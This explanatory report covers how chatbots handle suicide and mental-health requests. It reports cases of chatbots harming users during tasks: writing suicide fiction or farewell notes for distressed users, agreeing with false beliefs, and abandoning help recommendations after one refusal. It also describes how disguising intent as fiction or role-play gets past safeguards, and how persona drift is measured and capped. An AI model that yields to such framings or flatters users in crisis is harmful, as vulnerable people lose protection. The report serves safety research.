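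Clinicians agreed much more often when they checked replies for specific content. They gave the same verdict on 89.5% of the criteria for offering help, but agreed on whether a reply was good enough to send barely more often than chance would predict. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians who rated conversations with the VERA-MH rubric reached an agreement score of 0.77, above the usual minimum of 0.70 for reliable ratings. A detailed rubric makes ratings more consistent, but clinicians may still disagree about what it should include.

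There is also no agreed limit on what a chatbot may tell an adult. McBain suggested that chatbots might answer adults' questions up to high risk and children's up to medium risk, but should never answer very-high-risk questions. Elbarbary and colleagues, however, treat direct answers to some of the high-risk questions in McBain's study as a serious safety concern. Each company currently sets its own limits, but McBain's larger point was that clinical experts should set them through an agreed process, backed by a professional body or the law.

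## Handling requests framed as fiction, research or therapy

Wherever a company sets its limits, users will ask for the same text under different framings, meaning the purpose or setting they give for the request. For example, one person asks a chatbot for a goodbye letter, and another asks for the goodbye letter that a character leaves at the end of a story.

A developer can check how much the framing matters by imagining the reply without the story or research question around it. If the text would help someone harm themselves, the framing doesn't make it safer, because the information is just as usable when a fictional character says it. A chatbot can withhold that kind of information from everyone, so it doesn't have to decide who is telling the truth.

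A request for a goodbye letter is harder to judge because the letter contains no dangerous information. It is harmless to a novelist, but writing one can be part of how a suicidal person prepares to die. The right reply depends on who is asking, and the stated purpose is weak evidence of that because the chatbot can't check it. A suicidal user may also call the letter fiction without meaning to deceive. Someone who is ashamed of suicidal thoughts may find it easier to give them to a character, and may half believe it is only a story.

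### How a model overlooks distress it has already seen

A user might say that they have hardly slept for weeks and that nobody would miss them, then ten minutes later ask for help with a short story about a man who dies. Common Sense Media (2025) blames failures in such cases partly on chatbots processing messages independently. This is true of a classifier that scans one message at a time, or of a new chat with no memory of the last one. But within a single conversation, the model normally receives the earlier messages with the request, so it usually has the information it needs.

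More likely, the request outweighs the earlier messages. Developers train models to carry out the task they are given, and a request for a story is a very clear task, while earlier signs of distress are often indirect and contain no request. If the model then evaluates the request by its stated purpose, it only has to decide whether writing fiction is allowed, which it is. The person's lack of sleep doesn't affect that decision, only whether they should have this text tonight.

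The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. In a large evaluation of chatbots published in August 2026, Transluce found that many of the remaining problems arise when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. This explanation would also account for Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' finding that the models they tested could recognise a crisis and still answer as usual. Developers could therefore have the system assess the user's state from the whole conversation before deciding how to handle the request.

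### Stories

People have good reasons to write about suicide. Novelists and screenwriters do it for a living, students for class, and bereaved people to make sense of a death. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide at all can't help any of them with this writing.

Fiction also rarely needs dangerous information. A scene about suicide depends on what the characters feel and what happens to the people left behind, and guidelines for journalists and film-makers already advise leaving out the method. A chatbot can therefore help with nearly all of a story without describing the method, which could hurt a reader.

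The reply should change when the story starts to match the user's own life. The character may have the user's job, family and recent losses, or the user may care less about the plot than about how particular real people will react. Axios reports an example from Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist. While she was working on the evaluation, a friend showed her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for them, in which Claude predicted how Schwettmann might react. This is a good reason for a chatbot to stop and ask, although it does not prove that the writer was in danger, since a novelist might also put a real friend into a draft.

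### Academic questions

Students, nurses, teachers and worried relatives need facts about suicide, such as how common it is, which treatments work and how to talk to someone at risk. The five-point risk scale from the RAND study, which PsyPost describes, could help separate these questions from dangerous ones. Clinicians rated each question by what it asked for, so a claim to be a researcher would not have lowered its risk rating.

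A chatbot that withholds the most dangerous details does little to hinder real researchers, who have libraries, supervisors and ethics committees. Refusing to discuss the subject at all does much more harm, because a parent who wants to know the warning signs may have nobody else to ask at midnight.

A chatbot should become more careful when a user's questions shift from populations to one person, or from why people die to how they die, and when an academic question follows a personal disclosure. It can still answer the harmless part of the question, then acknowledge what the user said earlier and ask about it.

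### Role-play

In role-play, the chatbot speaks as a character, and often the user does too. People use it to rehearse hard conversations, such as telling a parent about an illness or asking a manager for leave. Trainee therapists can practise on a simulated client before meeting a real one. Role-play is the whole product on companion chatbots, so an operator can't ban it without closing the service.

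Playing a character can make it harder for a chatbot to help. A chatbot playing a medieval knight can't mention a crisis line without breaking character, and one playing a devoted partner may seem cruel if it suggests talking to somebody else. As the model plays the part more faithfully, it behaves less like an assistant that would notice danger. Transluce lists suicide role-play and creative writing among the behaviours that newer models still sometimes handle badly.

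When a user speaks about their own life through the character, or asks the character for permission, a promise or a shared ending, the chatbot should leave the role and say plainly that it has done so. It can ask about the user's safety in its own voice and offer to return to the scene later if that seems safe. An operator should write this exception into the system prompt of any chatbot that plays a character, because it would otherwise conflict with an instruction never to break character.

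### Therapy

Therapeutic framing takes two forms. The user or operator may give the model a therapist's role, or the user may present a request as part of therapy or healing.

ChatGPT eased depression in the ChatMind trial while playing a therapist, so the role is not dangerous in itself. But calling a model a therapist does not give it the clinical instructions that improved replies for Moore and colleagues, or any of a therapist's duties. The model may listen and validate but do nothing to involve other people, because the user appears to have a therapist already. Sophie Rottenberg's "Harry", whose conversations NPR examined, was one such role.

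Requests framed as therapy can also be legitimate. Therapists sometimes ask clients to write a letter they will never send, for instance to a parent who has died, and a chatbot can help someone find the words. The chatbot should respond differently when the exercise involves something no competent clinician would ask a client to do alone, such as rehearsing their own death, going without food or stopping prescribed medicine. It can ask who suggested the exercise and whether that person knows how the user has been feeling. A user who is working with a therapist can answer easily. If the answers show that the user is trying to treat themselves without one, the chatbot can help them find proper care.

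### Why a question costs less than a refusal

Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a story about suicide and 20 of them are in danger. If the chatbot refuses everyone, it needlessly turns away 980 people. It doesn't help the other 20 much either, because it hasn't found out who they are and, as Judd and colleagues warn, the refusal may discourage them from seeking help.

Now suppose the chatbot asks users how they are whenever it finds one of the signs described above. If the signs appear in 80% of the people in danger and 5% of the others, it will ask 16 people who need the question and 49 who don't. Those 49 lose a few seconds and still get their story. The chatbot misses four people in danger, so it should also leave dangerous details out of every story. These numbers are invented, but asking is worthwhile across a wide range of them because an unnecessary question does so little harm.

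### What Transluce found

Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with over a million messages in total, or roughly 20 per conversation. It tested 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It used 157 simulated users with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. If every variant was paired with every user, each pair had about four conversations.

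Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of these, such as helping someone reach human support, have well-understood effects on people in crisis. Clinicians have less evidence about whether the other seven do harm.

The newer models handled the clearest dangers much better than the old ones. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support more often. The newest models still reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

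Recent models were still willing to help with creative writing when details suggested that the story was about the user's own suicide. Transluce identified this problem only during the evaluation and calls it a grey area. It says that help with preparing for death is much rarer, but that the few remaining cases also tend to involve practical tasks, such as writing farewell notes to family. Axios groups stories and farewell notes together and reports that most models were too willing to help with them. The distinction matters to developers because a story about suicide can be legitimate, whereas it is almost never legitimate to help a user in evident distress write a farewell note.

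Replies increasingly combined concern for the user with harmful text, a pattern that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had also seen. Axios calls this an improvement on older systems, which more often produced harmful text without any concern, and the advice to seek support may well be decisive for some users. But if a test gives each reply one overall score, a kind opening could offset the harmful text that follows, so developers should score help and harm separately, as Transluce did.

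A developer should not expect the consumer app to fix these problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their apps with the developer interfaces that most researchers test. Apart from banners showing crisis resources, the models were not generally safer in the apps. Transluce could not compare the older models this way because the companies had already removed them from their apps, so those models' scores may not match what users experienced at the time.

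Many of the simulated users were designed to be difficult, so the percentages are not estimates of how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. They are better suited to comparing models, since each model faced the same simulated users. OpenAI and Anthropic also sent Transluce anonymised patterns from real conversations to make the simulated users more realistic, so two of the companies being tested had some part in shaping the test. Transluce has published the transcripts, the scores and a template of its legal agreements with the companies, so outsiders can check whether this affected the results.

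### Uneven protection across conditions

Transluce covered suicidal ideation, psychosis and mania. A second study from 2026 suggests that chatbots handle framed requests about other conditions much worse. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes how Annika Schoene, Cansu Canca and their colleagues tested eight chatbots on 16 conditions, including eating disorders, substance use, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress and depression around childbirth. The researchers sometimes stated a fictional user's harmful intention openly and sometimes hid it, for example by posing as a novelist.

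In *One Year Later...The Harms Persist, But So Do We!*, Schoene, Canca and colleagues (2026) found that most of the chatbots they tested withstood repeated attempts to get round their safeguards for suicide and self-harm, which the same researchers had found badly lacking in a 2025 study. The chatbots often gave way after very little prompting on other conditions, even when the fictional user was a minor. The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had an overall failure rate of 81%, and the paper reports rates of up to 100% for eating disorders, substance use disorder and major depression. The abstract mentions six proprietary models, but the university counts eight chatbots, perhaps because it also included models that are free to download.

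Hiding the user's intention consistently made safeguards more likely to fail. This is the most direct evidence that framing matters, because the researchers compared disguised requests with open ones. But the failures with open requests are harder to excuse, since the user had said what they intended to do.

The researchers designed their requests to defeat the safeguards, so the 81% failure rate does not measure how often ordinary questions about mental health get a harmful answer. They also seem to have counted refusal as the main form of success, though some of the replies they objected to would be reasonable for a different user. In one conversation, DeepSeek's chatbot described how a character could hide postpartum depression from her family and doctor. Novels about depression often contain such scenes, and a new mother who recognises herself in one may finally tell somebody. The same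 passage could also help a mother in danger hide her condition. A tester who knows only the request cannot judge whether the reply was right, so tests of framing should always specify who is asking.

Claude refused most often overall, and Grok did as well as Claude's Sonnet model. That is surprising, because a version of Grok came last in SIM-VAIL and a version of Sonnet came first. The two studies may have tested different versions, and they also set different tasks. The Northeastern study measured whether a chatbot would hand over sensitive information, while SIM-VAIL mostly measured whether it would go along with a user's distorted thinking. A chatbot can do well on one and badly on the other, so a buyer needs results for both.

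Protection is probably uneven partly because companies have worked hardest on suicide and self-harm, the subjects that brought them lawsuits and headlines. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published policies on both, but Northeastern notes that these do not explicitly extend to many of the other conditions. OpenAI has added more safeguards for the two subjects since the Raine family sued. Researchers have had similar priorities. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most evaluations in this field have concentrated on emergencies, leaving a gap in knowledge about other needs. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, tested as teenagers might use them, handled explicit content about suicide better than before but remained unsafe across the wider range of conditions.

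Schoene argues that companies with safeguards for suicide "could do that for substance use, eating disorders or anything else". They could certainly do more, but copying the suicide safeguards would not always work, because those requests often contain words that a classifier can detect. A person with an eating disorder may ask about meals, exercise and weight in much the same words as millions of healthy people, and a chatbot cannot refuse all such requests. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) asked clinical experts which wording tends to trigger harmful replies on eating disorders, then made the requests steadily more dangerous. The models adapted to the requests instead of keeping to a safe limit.

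Substance use is different because a chatbot that refuses the whole subject could itself cause harm. Health services give people who use drugs frank information to keep them alive. For each condition, a developer needs clinicians to specify what is dangerous, for whom, and what the chatbot should offer instead. Clinicians would not have set the priorities Canca found in some models, which were more guarded about gambling or insomnia than about eating disorders or bipolar disorder, which she considers much more dangerous.

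### What is known about therapeutic framing

There is much less evidence about requests framed as therapy than about requests framed as fiction. To isolate the effect of a therapy framing, researchers would have to change only the framing and keep the user, the earlier conversation and the request the same. None of the large evaluations did this. Transluce kept the simulated users constant and changed the model. Weilnhammer and colleagues changed the user's vulnerability. Northeastern compared open and hidden intentions, and its published failure rates don't separate therapy from other disguises.

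*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) comes closest to testing the therapist's role. Language models acted as psychotherapists for simulated patients, whose simulated private thoughts the researchers could read. One risk was co-rumination, in which two people go over a problem repeatedly until it seems worse. After one exchange, a simulated patient privately reflected, "This feels validating, but confirms my hopelessness". Someone reading only the conversation might have mistaken the therapist's reply for good empathy.

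A language model wrote that reflection, so it illustrates how validation could do harm but does not record what a real patient felt. Some reviewers found the simulated patients realistic, especially when the patients rejected help or broke promises. But the study did not compare a model in a therapist's role with the same model as an ordinary assistant, so it is unclear whether the role caused the problem or the model would have agreed just as readily without it.

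Playing a therapist may make a model more validating and less likely to refer the user elsewhere, but it could also lead the model to ask better questions. A fairly simple experiment would help settle this. Researchers could write each request in five versions, one plain and one for each of the four framings, and test each one after a calm conversation and again after one with signs of distress. They could then measure how much each framing adds to the risk and whether a model detects the distress at all. They would also need to count unnecessary refusals after the calm conversations, because otherwise a chatbot that refused everything would score best.

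### The same request from two people

Two people might ask a chatbot for help with a short story in which a man has died by suicide and the last page is the letter he left for his sister. Neither asks for any detail of how he died. Nadia is a writer whose brother died two years ago, while Tom is at risk of suicide himself. Their requests are identical, so the chatbot can tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation.

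| Earlier in the conversation | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| The story | Has shared two chapters and asked about the sister's part | Has not mentioned writing before |
| The man in it | Based on her brother, with changes she explains | Has Tom's job, his debts and a sister with the same name |
| Own state | Sad near the anniversary, but sleeping and seeing friends | Has barely slept and says his family would manage better without him |
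| Time | Wants to read it to her writing group next month | Wants it finished tonight |

The rows distinguish Tom from Nadia only in combination, since plenty of writers work late and first novels are full of characters who resemble their authors. Tom's remark about his family matters most, and it would call for a question even if he had never mentioned a story.

The chatbot should help Nadia write the letter. It might ask how her brother talked and what she wishes he had said, and suggest that the story stay with the sister after she finishes reading. It shouldn't make his death look like a solution to his problems. People who have lost someone to suicide are at higher risk themselves, so the chatbot can also say that this must be a hard page to write and ask how she is finding it. If she says she's fine and wants to continue, the chatbot should go back to helping with the letter.

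The chatbot should not write the letter for Tom, and should tell him why without accusing him of lying. It can say that the man in the story sounds a lot like him, mention what he said about his family, and ask directly whether he is thinking about killing himself. If he says yes, it should treat the conversation as a crisis and help him get someone to come over. It can also offer to help him write a different message to his sister, telling her he is having a terrible night and asking her to call.

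IBTimes UK (2026) reports that in tests by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, GPT-5.2 refused to draft a letter for a simulated patient with delusions. Offering to help with a safer message goes a step further, because the person still has something to send.

Tom may answer that it is only a story. The chatbot can believe him and still put off the letter, since a delay does a writer little harm. It should keep talking with him about how he is, and it shouldn't eventually give in, as ChatGPT did with Sophie Rottenberg's note.

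Sometimes the request is the first message in a new chat, so the chatbot has none of the context in the table. Before writing anything, it can ask what the story is about and what led the person to write it. Nadia would probably be glad to explain. Tom might say something he has not told anyone else.

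## Keeping safeguards from weakening in long emotional conversations

A chatbot's safeguards can weaken during a long conversation, even when the person has never tried to get round them and has given the chatbot far more context than it had at the start. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in August 2025, the month the Raine family sued. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The company did not publish a failure rate or say how long a conversation had to be before this happened.

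Outside tests also found problems in longer conversations. In SIM-VAIL, concerning replies grew worse as conversations went on, and in some of DistressBench's longer conversations, the chatbot mentioned a source of help early but left it out of the final reply. Researchers have suggested three causes, and more than one may affect the same conversation. Early instructions and warning signs may lose influence as text accumulates, training for warmth may make a model more likely to agree with the user, and the user's emotional disclosures may move the model away from the assistant character its developer trained.

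### How early text loses influence

Language models use a mechanism called attention to weight the earlier tokens when they compute the next one. The weights add up to one, so each new message leaves less for the text before it. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 500-token system prompt would get half of it when the text totalled 1,000 tokens, and 2.5% at 20,000. Real models don't spread attention evenly and can give a short instruction a lot of weight, but they still seem to follow instructions less closely as conversations get longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. Li and colleagues suggested fading attention as one reason.

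*SEQUOR* (2026) measured how well models followed instructions over 50 turns. Even when a model had to follow just one instruction from the first turn, its accuracy fell steadily. When the researchers added or replaced instructions at random points, accuracy dropped by an average of 27% between the first turn and the last. The study tested ordinary instructions rather than crisis procedures, so the figure can't be applied to suicide safeguards, but operators have little reason to expect their own instructions to hold up better.

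Long conversations mainly threaten safeguards that an operator writes into the system prompt. What a model learned in training is stored in the network and doesn't recede as the text grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites work showing that models which lose track of a user's instructions eventually return to their default behaviour. That default may be fairly safe if the model has good crisis training, but it may not be for a companion chatbot whose only crisis procedure is a paragraph in the system prompt.

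The user's early messages can lose influence in the same way. The model still receives a worrying remark from 10,000 words earlier, but that remark is now a tiny part of the text.

### Warmth and agreement

Developers want chatbots to sound warm, which is a sensible aim for distressed users. But people who want to seem warm often soften the truth or avoid contradicting each other, and models learn from text people wrote. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether training a model for warmth also makes it more agreeable. The first version appeared in July 2025 as *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

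The Oxford researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On average, the warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, so anyone who reads only that may expect a larger average effect than the main comparison found.

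The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the message contained both a false belief and an emotion. A person in despair often expresses both, and a model with this tendency is more likely to agree with the false belief.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, to check that the extra training wasn't the problem. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models refused openly harmful requests as often as the originals did, so a developer who tests only refusals would not notice the change. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect than training for it, so an operator who wants a gentler tone should probably try instructions first.

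These tests used single messages with clear right answers, so they show how sadness and mistaken beliefs affect one reply, but not how replies change over forty messages. A long emotional conversation gives the model many more occasions to agree, and each agreement becomes part of the text it works from. Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study in which models' accuracy losses from sycophancy compounded over several turns. The five models are old, but the tendency persists. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports on a study by UNESCO and University College London in which users could quickly get popular models to abandon established scientific facts.

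### Finding the assistant character inside a model

A model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of people and characters. Later training makes one of them, a helpful assistant, its default. Persona drift is a gradual departure from that character within a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) presents a way to measure this drift from the model's internal activations. The researchers, some of whom worked at Anthropic, studied three models whose weights anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

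As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, in which some directions correspond to recognisable traits. Lu and colleagues looked for the direction that separates the assistant from other characters:

1. They wrote instructions for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions in each role, using five versions of the instructions. That gave 1,200 replies per role.
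2. A judge model picked out the replies in which the model fully played the role. The researchers averaged the activations over those replies to get one list of numbers for each role.
3. They had the model answer the same questions as itself and averaged those activations too.
4. They subtracted the average of all the roles from the average for the default assistant. The result is the Assistant Axis.

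A separate analysis of how the roles differed supports this choice of direction. In all three models, the roles varied most along a range with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was close to the end with the evaluators.

The researchers also tested whether the axis affects behaviour. They used prompts that tell a model to play someone likely to comply with a harmful request. These prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the assistant end of the axis, harmful replies became significantly less common, mostly because the model answered with a harmless alternative.

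Playing a therapist doesn't seem to be what moves a model furthest from the assistant character. When the researchers pushed models with no assistant training yet towards that character, they more often described themselves in supportive professional roles, including therapist. This fits the evidence from the ChatMind trial that the role is not dangerous in itself, and suggests looking at what the user says.

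### Drift in therapy-like conversations

To see when models drift, Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. All three models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three other models simulated the user. None of the simulated users was trying to break a safeguard.

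The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability tended to produce replies far from the assistant end, while requests for a checklist or a technical explanation produced replies close to it. So by the fortieth message, a model may be far from its usual character mainly because the person is saying more painful things than at the start, and not just because drift has built up over time.

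This also means a model that has drifted can return to its usual behavior. In one test, Qwen consistently answered harmful questions while playing a criminal. After a series of ordinary practical questions, it returned to its usual range and refused the next harmful question about half the time. Helping a person in despair can also involve practical tasks, such as planning the next hour or drafting a message to a friend. De-escalation might therefore help return the model to its usual range as well as calm the person, although nobody seems to have tested this.

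To test whether drift is linked to worse replies, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and an unrelated question, measured where its reply fell on the axis, and then asked a harmful question. The first reply's distance from the assistant character correlated with the rate of harmful second replies at 0.39 to 0.52, which means it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Other factors also mattered, including which character the model had moved towards. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies close to the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

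This correlation comes from two-turn tests with assigned roles, and the harmful questions covered subjects such as ransomware. It doesn't measure how often drift in a therapy-like conversation ends in harm. The study's only evidence on that is a few individual cases. In one, Qwen presented itself as the user's only companion, supported their withdrawal from other people and missed a possible reference to suicide. In another, Llama supported a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. Both models had drifted gradually before giving these responses, and Llama had been more cautious at first.

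### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent drift with activation capping. Despite the name, the method sets a minimum: it stops the activations from falling too far towards the role-playing end of the axis. At each chosen layer, the system replaces the activations h with h′:

h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. The product h·v multiplies each number in h by the matching number in v and adds the results, which gives the size of h in the direction of the axis. The min function picks the smaller of its two values.

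Suppose τ is 5 and h·v is 2. Then h·v − τ is −3, which is smaller than 0, so the formula subtracts −3v, which is the same as adding 3v. Because v has a length of 1, the component along the axis rises from 2 to 5. If h·v is 7, then h·v − τ is 2, so the smaller value is 0 and h doesn't change. In both cases the rest of h stays the same, so the model keeps most of its information about the subject and the wording.

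The researchers applied the method to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set the minimum at the 25th percentile of a large sample of replies, about where the default assistant's average reply falls. Many normal replies must therefore get a small push too, so it's important to check that the method doesn't damage the model's abilities.

Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 of the role-playing prompts. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. But if the starting rates were like those in the earlier test, a quarter to a third of the prompts would still have drawn harmful replies. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and minimums and reported the best one, so the result may somewhat overstate the benefit. In replays of the case studies, the capped models still offered comfort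 but suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. The replays reused the original user messages, so they can't show how a person would have responded to the better replies.

A company should be careful about relying on these results for a current product. Lu and colleagues tested capping on only two of their three models. None of the three was among the most capable models at the time, and none used the step-by-step reasoning that many newer models use. All the users in the drift experiment were simulated. The method also assumes that a single direction captures the assistant character, which the researchers think is probably an oversimplification. Capping requires control of the model's activations while it runs, so a company that rents a model through an ordinary developer interface can't use it.

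Capping may also need separate settings for each language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found the axis in Qwen 3 32B for 31 languages. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the model's default state was below the minimum set for English, so capping at that minimum would alter ordinary replies before any drift. Yoo and colleagues did not test whether this makes the replies worse. They found that pushing the model towards the assistant end of the axis cut harmful replies from 51% to 23% across nine languages, which supports the basic idea behind capping outside English.

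### How early a chatbot can give way

Some failures happen well before a conversation reaches 40 messages. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran conversations of up to 20 turns between 50 simulated patients and three chatbots (DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3). They stopped a conversation as soon as the chatbot crossed a boundary, for example by guaranteeing that everything would be fine, taking on a professional's responsibilities or presenting itself as the patient's main support. The simulated patients followed a fixed plan in one version of the test and adapted to the chatbot's replies in the other.

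| | Fixed plan | Adaptive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a boundary failure | 87.3% | 88% |
| Average turn of the first failure | 9.21 | 4.64 |

Adaptive pressure hardly changed how many conversations failed, but it halved the time to failure. About half of the failures were guarantees, such as telling users that they will definitely be fine. Many people would see nothing wrong with such promises, which partly explains the high failure rates, but they can strengthen the cycle of reassurance in panic disorder or OCD. Approval of self-harm was much rarer.

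The rates depend heavily on one model. GPT-5.2 wrote the patient profiles, including the boundaries, played the patients and judged the replies, although the researchers checked a sample of the conversations by hand. The patients were also meant to pressure the chatbots, so the test can't show how soon a chatbot would fail with someone who only wanted comfort.

A chatbot may stop recommending outside help after even mild resistance from the user. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested 17 chatbots in September 2026 with a simulated user who disclosed suicidal thoughts and politely declined every suggestion of outside help. All 17 recommended such help at first, nearly always in the first reply. After a single refusal, eight stopped recommending it in at least half of their conversations. The average number of refusals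 through which a chatbot kept recommending help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94, out of a possible 10, for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

A chatbot can be persistent and still respond poorly. After a user refused outside help, the Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply but rarely mentioned outside help again. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help, but once the user changed the subject, it asked about safety in only 0.7% of replies. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what was stopping the person from seeking it. Ursula Whiteside noticed the same gap in Sophie Rottenberg's log.

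Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's support. These chatbots seem to be agreeing with users who had just asked them to take that role, but the study can't establish the cause. Conversation length isn't the main reason they stopped recommending help, since they often did so after one refusal. In all five cases where the study could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one was less persistent in recommending help, so developers can't assume that an upgrade will solve the problem. The study tested the chatbots through developer interfaces without a system prompt, and an operator could add instructions for what to do after a refusal.

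### Safety summaries and their privacy cost

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations when a serious safety concern arises. If someone discloses suicidal intent on Monday and asks an ambiguous question in a new chat on Tuesday, the summary can help ChatGPT recognize why the question may be dangerous. Common Sense Media's testers found no such link between conversations when they started new chats with Claude. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to notice signs that emerge gradually within a single conversation.

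The company measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply in difficult simulated cases:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Across separate conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after. If the 50% is a relative improvement, safe replies could have risen from 60% to 90% of cases, or from only 20% to 30%. The improvement within one conversation may also come more from the new training than from the summaries. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without summaries, which suggests that the summaries don't make ChatGPT noticeably more guarded with other users.

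Summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A mistake could affect a person's later chats. For example, if a summary recorded a novelist's plot as the novelist's own plan, ChatGPT could treat harmless questions as suspicious.

Even an accurate summary reduces a user's privacy. People may open a new chat to leave the last one behind, and many of those who confide in chatbots have told nobody else. The primer *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) notes that people expect privacy when they disclose suicidal thoughts, yet preventing suicide often requires sharing information. OpenAI says that it keeps summaries for a "limited time" but doesn't specify how long, and its announcement doesn't mention whether users can read, correct or delete them. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* sets a 30-day limit on any copies of temporary chats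 that the company keeps for safety reasons. A company that adopts summaries should publish a similar limit, tell users that the summaries exist and avoid using them for advertising or general personalisation.

A narrow summary is still safer than unrestricted memory. The primer warns that memory can support delusions across conversations and deepen dependence on the chatbot. A note that someone disclosed a suicide plan two days ago keeps the warning but leaves out forty messages in which the chatbot agreed with the person.

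### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | What it does | Evidence so far | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation capping | Keeps activations near the assistant character | Nearly 60% fewer harmful replies to role-playing prompts, in two models | Needs access to the model's internals |
| Safety summaries | Bring back earlier warning signs | Improvements of 39% to 50% on suicide and self-harm in OpenAI's tests, together with new training | Store sensitive notes about users |
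| Reminders | Repeat key instructions near the latest message | Restored the usual assistant style in long coding sessions | Untested with people in distress |
| Breaks | Suggest that the user stop for a while | Effect on safeguards unknown | The user can carry on, and the model hasn't changed |
| Session limits | End the conversation at a set length | Effect on safeguards unknown | Can cut off someone in danger |

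Reminders are the easiest to add, because an operator can insert text into the conversation without access to the model's internals. The best evidence for them comes from software development. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions, mostly coding, and used one of them to test 23 models. Seventeen of the models clearly moved away from their usual cautious style when answering questions such as which programming language they preferred. This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models steady, but the *ContextEcho* sessions were far longer, and Ding and Yu's team measured style, not activations or harmful replies.

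One short exchange that restated the assistant's role and showed the expected kind of answer restored the usual style in nearly all the models where the researchers tried it. Placebo exchanges suggested that part of the benefit came from the interruption itself, not the wording. Summarizing the earlier conversation, as coding tools do to save space, did not reliably reset the style. The shift was often already present at the earliest point Ding and colleagues measured, so an operator shouldn't wait until message fifty to add the first reminder.

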